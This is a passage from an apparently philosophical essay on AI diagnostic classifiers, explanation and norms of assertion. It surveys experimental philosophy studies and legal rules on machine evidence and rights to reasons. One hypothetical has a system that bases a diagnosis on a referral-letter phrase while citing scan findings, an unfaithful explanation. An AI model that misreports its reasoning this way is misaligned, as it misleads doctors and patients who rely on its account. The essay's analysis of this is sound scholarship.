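2. The world behaves in such a way that the network correctly maps this kind of input to an output.
3. So the output is true.

This may be an excellent reason to believe the output, but the second step includes no law, cause or mechanism that would explain it. By contrast, programmers build the equations that govern moving air into a conventional weather simulation, and those equations help to explain a storm even if nobody can follow all the calculations. Networks trained on past weather need almost no meteorology, and some now predict better than conventional simulations. Such a network may contain an explanation, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does, so she can't accept that explanation or reason with it. At most she can believe that there is one. Beisbart compares this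 to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

A hearer can learn more by investigating the model. In one study, researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets and found that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built other parts of Newton's physics into the network, so Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". In another study, a machine learning model reproduced global warming only when its input included the effects of human activity, which suggests that human activity is a cause. That inference is sound only if no other cause changes along with the input, and researchers need prior knowledge to rule out such a cause.

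In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) is more optimistic about opaque models. She argues that the main limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain. Her first example is a model anyone can follow. Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated, which shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. But the model doesn't explain segregation in any real city without evidence that people there move for such reasons.

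Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it so routinely that having been tested reveals little about whether a patient has it. This suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

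The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers thought this supported a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also responded to grooming and how people pose for dating profiles. Sullivan concludes that the melanoma network can give the most understanding and this one the least, so opacity can't explain the difference.

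Sullivan's comparison shows that opacity isn't the only limit on understanding, but not that opacity is harmless. Beisbart replies that strong evidence for a link may establish only that a model tracks a real correlation. To get closer to understanding why a particular patient has a disease, doctors would at least have to know which parts of the record led Deep Patient to predict it. Sullivan grants that people understand little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. She also recommends saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a proxy, such as snow in a picture of a wolf. Reducing link uncertainty can therefore require some knowledge of what happens inside the model. It also helps that a dermatologist can look at the mole herself.

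Beisbart and Sullivan write mostly about understanding why something happens, such as why a patient falls ill. Carter and Gordon require only an understanding of why a diagnosis was made. For this easier task, Beisbart's conditions would require a doctor to have the actual reasons for the diagnosis, accept them on good grounds, and be able to say what finding would have changed it.

### What Derek and his doctor can learn from the result

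Suppose Derek has pancreatic cancer, and the classifier responds to his tumour and returns only "pancreatic cancer". If most of its positive results at this hospital are false, Derek and his doctor cannot know from this result that he has cancer, though they can know that the software flagged his scan.

If the hospital has shown that its alarms are nearly always right for patients like Derek, his doctor may know that he has cancer. Derek may know it too if he has good reason to trust her or the hospital, even if he has never heard of the test record. The doctor learns more from the same two words than he does, because she understands the disease and can work out which treatments to consider and which symptoms to expect. But neither understands why this scan led to this diagnosis.

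Now suppose the system adds a faithful explanation, that there is a mass in the head of the pancreas and the duct behind it is blocked. The doctor looks at the scan, finds both and can say why the mass isn't a cyst. She now understands the diagnosis and no longer has to rely on the system. Derek can understand part of it. He can explain to his wife that something is blocking a duct, but he can't say what would have pointed to inflammation instead.

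A faithful explanation helps less if the doctor can't see what it describes. A system like REDMOD might truthfully report that it responded to a fine pattern in the tissue. The doctor could repeat this to Derek, but she couldn't use it to judge whether a similar scan should lead to the same diagnosis. She wouldn't understand why the pattern was evidence unless other research had connected it to early tumours. A faithful explanation can also give her a reason to drop a true diagnosis, as it would if the system had relied on the scanner's mark.

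An unfaithful explanation can still lead Derek's doctor to the truth. Suppose the system based its diagnosis on a phrase in the referral letter but cites a mass and a blocked duct, both of which are on the scan. Once she finds them, she understands why Derek should have this diagnosis. But she now wrongly thinks the system can recognise a mass, and that may harm the next patient if she doesn't check the scan. Derek can't check his own scan. His beliefs about his pancreas may be true, but until his doctor confirms them, they rest only on the output of a system that would have given the same explanation for a scan without a mass.

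If there is no mass, the doctor can discover this by looking, which gives her reason to doubt both the diagnosis and the explanation. Derek goes home with a false account of his own scan. He may think he understands his diagnosis better than if the system had given no reasons, and he may be less likely to ask for reasons.

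## What people and institutions expect of a speaker

The doctor may owe Derek reasons even if he never asks for them. Lackey thinks the duty to give them is epistemic, Milne traces it to the doctor's social role, and Bird and Hills trace it to the particular relationship between doctor and patient. These philosophers rely mainly on their own reactions to invented cases. Others have since asked a few thousand members of the public about such cases, mostly to find out whether a speaker needs knowledge to assert something.

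The answers matter because many people in the debate claim to describe a rule that speakers already follow. If they are right, competent speakers' judgments are evidence about the rule, much as their sense of what sounds grammatical is evidence about grammar. But a survey can't settle what the rule ought to be. Patients might expect too little of a machine because they have grown used to it, or too much because of its advertising. *No Knowledge Required* (Reuter and Brössel 2018) distinguishes the norm a society has from the norm it should have, and says little about the second. A survey may also fail to show where an expectation comes from, since a patient could feel equally let down whether the speaker broke an epistemic rule or a professional duty.

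### Experiments in favour of knowledge

The first experiments supported a strict norm. In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri gave 66 Americans a story about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember them all. She keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Participants read either that the inventory was right or that it was wrong, then said whether Maria "should" tell her guest that she owned the watch. Three per cent said no when the inventory was right, compared with more than 80 per cent when it was wrong, although Maria had the same evidence in both versions.

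Raising the stakes made little difference. In a test with 105 new participants, the person asking was a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor, and between 65 and 74 per cent said that Maria should not claim to have the missing watch. Another 116 people chose her answer from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". Turri reports in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion* that when the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was that she "probably" had the watch. When it was right, most people chose a flat assertion on exactly the same evidence. They were using a fact that Maria didn't have, so the result does not clearly support hedging when the evidence is imperfect.

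These results concern truth, but a claim can be true without anyone knowing it. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), Turri therefore varied whether the speaker knew the claim was true. In one of the stories he gave to 193 people, an employee asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados have vitamin K. When people were told that Mallory knew they did, 94 per cent agreed that she "should say" that they do, compared with 4 per cent when people were told that she "doesn't know whether" they did.

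Someone who doesn't know whether avocados have vitamin K may also have no opinion about it and no evidence. Turri therefore ran two further experiments, using a story about coffee, to separate knowledge from belief and evidence. In one, with 95 participants, Mallory always believed the claim, and in the other, with 85, she always had evidence for it. Knowledge still made a large difference. On a six-point scale, average agreement fell from 5.50 to 2.53 when she believed the claim without knowing it, and from 5.69 to 3.19 when she had evidence without knowledge. These results are good evidence that belief isn't enough, but weaker evidence against a justification norm, because a person can have some evidence for a claim without having enough to justify it.

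A later study by Turri, Friedman and Keefner has the same weakness. In its scenario, the health department has botched a test and wrongly declared a beach unsafe for swimming. Alicia examines the water and, depending on the version, thinks, is certain or knows that it is safe. Participants tended to agree that she should tell other visitors in the version where she knows, but not in the other two. They may have thought that she lacked justification in those two, since examining the water at the beach seems a poor reason to overrule an official test, however certain she is.

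### The dispute over "should"

Reuter and Brössel think Turri's question was ambiguous, because "should" can express either an obligation or what would serve a person's goals. They illustrate this with a task from child psychology in which somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room. If you ask where the owner should look for it, a natural answer is the new place, because that is where it is, but the owner wouldn't break any rule by looking in the old place. Similarly, a reader might say that Maria should not claim to have the watch, because the claim is false and she wants to give a true answer, without thinking that she would break a rule of assertion.

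Reuter and Brössel gave 213 people a story very close to Turri's. Asked whether Maria *should* tell her guest that she had the watch, 18.5 per cent said yes, but 76.9 per cent said yes when asked whether she was *permitted* to. When Reuter and Brössel removed the sentence saying that Maria knew her records were imperfect, most people approved of her false statement, even with "should" in the question. Many of those who objected in the original version had explained that she knew the database could fail and ought to have checked.

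A hospital always knows that its classifier can fail, so it resembles the original Maria in this respect. If the results apply to hospitals, people might still let the hospital state a well-supported diagnosis, but many would say that it should check first.

In a second study, Reuter and Brössel compared a justified but false assertion with an unjustified but true one. In the first version, Maria says that her watch is in her safe, where she saw it recently, but a burglar has taken it. Of 44 people, 90.9 per cent said that she was permitted to say this. In the other version, Maria has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that it isn't in the safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. Of 43 people, 25.6 per cent said that she was permitted to say this, and 48.8 per cent said that she wasn't. The rest gave no clear verdict.

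Kneer's *The norm of assertion* (2018) found the same pattern with a stopped clock. In the experiment, June reads the time from a station clock and is about to tell a friend on the phone. Some of the 337 participants read that the clock had stopped but happened to be right. Only 34 per cent of these said that June knew the time, but 93 per cent said it was appropriate or permitted for her to state it. Her answer is improper under the knowledge norm, but most of these participants accepted it.

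Kneer also tested whether belief is enough to make an assertion acceptable. The 149 participants read about Carlos, who tells a woman at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. Some read that he had seen this on the departures board, and others that he only had a hunch. In the first case, 93 per cent found his statement acceptable. In the second, only 16 per cent did, although 85 per cent agreed that he believed his hunch.

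*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) covers 1,091 people and three languages. In one story, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car but doesn't know that she has switched to a German one. At least three-quarters of participants in each country thought that he should still say that she drives an American car. In the airport story, between 96 and 99 per cent accepted Carlos's statement when he had seen the board. When he had a hunch, 12 per cent accepted it in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan.

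The following table shows how often people approved of a false statement that the speaker had good reason to believe.

| Study | Speaker | Wording | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri, 2013 | Maria, who knows her records are imperfect | should | under 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria, who knows her records are imperfect | should | 18.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria, who knows her records are imperfect | permitted | 76.9% |
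| Reuter and Brössel | Maria, with no mention of imperfect records | should | 62.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria, with no mention of imperfect records | permitted | 87.8% |
| Kneer, 2018 | June, whose clock is wrong | should | 65% |
| Kneer, 2018 | June, whose clock is wrong | permitted or appropriate | 85% |
| Kneer, 2021 | Bob, in three countries | should | 75–83% |

In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri replies that Kneer's 2018 experiments compared assertion with knowledge unfairly. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether Bob should make the statement, but had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked about his knowledge. That contrast makes people less willing to say that someone knows. Turri gave a new group the false version of Bob's story, with matching options for the two questions. With plain options, 93 per cent said that Bob should make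 the statement and 60 per cent said that he knew it was true. When the options were "only thinks he should" and "actually should", with a similar contrast for knowledge, the figures fell to 22 and 2 per cent.

Turri is right that Kneer's questions exaggerated the gap between assertion and knowledge, but his results don't restore the knowledge norm. If 60 per cent of people say that Bob knows something false, many are probably describing how things seem to Bob, as Turri suggests. The wording "actually should" may also encourage people to think about what would turn out well for Bob, which is the reading of "should" that caused the original dispute. Turri also defends a weaker claim than Williamson does, calling knowledge "a central norm" of assertion that may have exceptions and may apply alongside other norms.

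In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) investigated what people meant by "should". They repeated the first Maria experiment and asked participants to explain their answers. Most had been thinking about what would serve Maria's aims, not about a rule. The researchers then changed the wording, including the tense, so that most people took the question to be about a rule. Participants now overwhelmingly judged that false statements based on good evidence were allowed.

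Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that people were only excusing Maria, just as many participants in Turri and Blouw's experiments excused people who broke rules by accident. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore let their participants say that Maria had broken the norm inadvertently, and almost nobody chose this option. This makes the reply much less plausible, at least for ordinary conversation.

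Kneer and Marsili review the evidence in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that current findings support the justification norm or something close to it. They think truth still matters to whether an assertion succeeds, but not to whether the speaker may make it. They also cite experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella in which confident speakers who were wrong but had good evidence kept their credibility, while those who were right without good evidence lost some.

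Kneer and Marsili ran several of the experiments they review, as Turri did for his own review. Their case is still stronger, because the ambiguity of "should" explains both Turri's results and the different results others got.

### Doctors and other experts

None of these stories tests Lackey's claim about experts, because Maria, June, Carlos and Bob aren't speaking as specialists and nobody asks them to explain a difficult judgment. Reuter and Brössel suspect that the norm may be stricter for a doctor, though they did not test this. A patient usually has to accept a doctor's word because he can't assess her reasons, so the doctor may need knowledge, or nearly infallible justification.

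The experiments also leave open whether knowledge can be insufficient for assertion. Researchers could give people the Doctor case and vary whether Matilda has seen the scan, making clear that she knows the diagnosis either way. They could ask separately whether she was entitled to assert the diagnosis and whether she had done her job properly. If most people said that she was entitled to assert it but had done her job badly, that would favour Milne's view. If they said that she wasn't entitled to assert it, Lackey would have better evidence than her own reaction to the case. Either result would still depend on how people understood "entitled", as the dispute over "should" shows.

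### Whether understanding governs explanations

In *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, Turri proposes that an assertion should express knowledge and an explanation should express understanding, which might settle part of the dispute. He defines an explanation as a speech act made up of one or more assertions that answer a question such as why or how something happened.

His evidence resembles the conversational evidence for the knowledge norm. "Do you understand why the fire started?" can serve as a request for an explanation, and "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" excuses a person from giving one. It also sounds absurd when someone offers to explain an event and admits in the same breath that she doesn't understand it. Turri also argues for the proposal from three premises:

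1. Knowledge is the norm of assertion.
2. An explanation consists of assertions that answer questions such as why or how.
3. To understand something is to know the answers to such questions.

If all three are true, the norm of explanation is just the knowledge norm applied to a special kind of assertion.

On this proposal, Matilda may tell Derek that he has cancer if she knows it, but she may not explain what in the scan shows it. Turri doesn't discuss machines, but applied to them, the proposal would let a classifier that knows a diagnosis state it without giving reasons. A language model that also described a mass and a widened duct would need to understand why they supported the diagnosis. If it took the description from textbooks and not from Derek's scan, the explanation would be improper even if stating the diagnosis was proper.

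The third premise is doubtful, since people can know an explanation they barely understand. In Turri's example, a speaker who says that a short circuit caused a fire needs only to know that it did. Someone could learn this from a firefighter without being able to say what a short circuit is. If that is enough for understanding, Turri's norm requires much less than Carter and Gordon do.

Turri's argument includes no experiments. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, found that people more readily call a speech act an explanation when it causes understanding in the hearer. This supports a link between the two, but it concerns what counts as an explanation, not what a speaker needs before giving one. Turri's proposal also doesn't cover when a speaker owes anyone an explanation. Lackey thinks that an expert who gives a flat diagnosis already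 owes the patient at least a partial explanation, so she could accept Turri's norm for explanations and still reject his norm for assertions.

### What people expect of machines

People might hold machines to different standards. NIHAI, a European research project led by Kneer, studies what people expect from conversations with AI and how they react when those expectations are not met. According to HERA's *NIHAI*, the project is still studying assertion norms for chatbots and human speakers and preparing papers on them. Another study in progress examines how training on human feedback relates to norms of assertion.

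In the project's completed work, which is about related questions, Kneer and Viehoff found that people judged AI systems and humans by different moral standards. When fairness conflicted with overall benefit, people favoured the fair option more often for an AI system than for a human. This is a reason not to assume that the results for Maria and June also hold for chatbots.

*Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* (Kneer, Loi and Christen, 2025) compared trust in an AI system with trust in a human expert of equal ability. The experiments had 1,276 participants and covered five areas in which people use AI. About half of the participants trusted the two equally, but the results varied considerably by area. A patient who trusts a doctor more than an equally accurate classifier must be responding to something other than accuracy. It could be the doctor's ability to explain herself,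 but it could also be familiarity or a preference for dealing with a person.

Participants also held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, and blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. So people seem to expect someone to answer for a machine's mistakes even when they don't fully blame the machine. This fits the idea that a hospital must take responsibility for the diagnoses its software sends out, though responsibility for harm is different from making an assertion.

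*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied ethical decisions made with the help of an expert. Participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy than equivalent AI systems, but less capable. People may therefore want a human to give a moral verdict even if they think a machine would be better at the task. Neither study examined whether a machine may state a conclusion it can't explain.

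### What institutions require

American courts mainly require expert testimony to be reliable. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule's current wording took effect in December 2023. A good general record is not enough to meet this standard. The rule doesn't require understanding as such, but an expert who couldn't give any reasons would struggle to show that she had applied her methods reliably to the case.

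In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have covered that output coming from a witness. The party offering the output would have to show that it was reliable. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, so it would not cover a thermometer reading but might cover a complex classifier's diagnosis.

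Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation that controls the data. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn how the system had actually used the personal data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. The right may not help Derek if a doctor weighs the classifier's result and makes the decision herself, because the decision may then not be fully automated.

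The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to reasons. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the organisation using the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so Derek may have no claim under this article. Manufacturers of medical devices must separately show that their products are safe and perform as intended, which is a demand for reliability.

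Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who compared explanation with validation) proposed in 2020 that patients should be able to contest diagnoses made with AI. To do so, patients would need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the medical staff. Those who provide the diagnosis would have to provide evidence of reliability and some information about how they reached it, but not a full account of the system's reasoning. Derek could use this information to ask for a radiologist's opinion, even if nobody could tell him what in his scan had raised the score.
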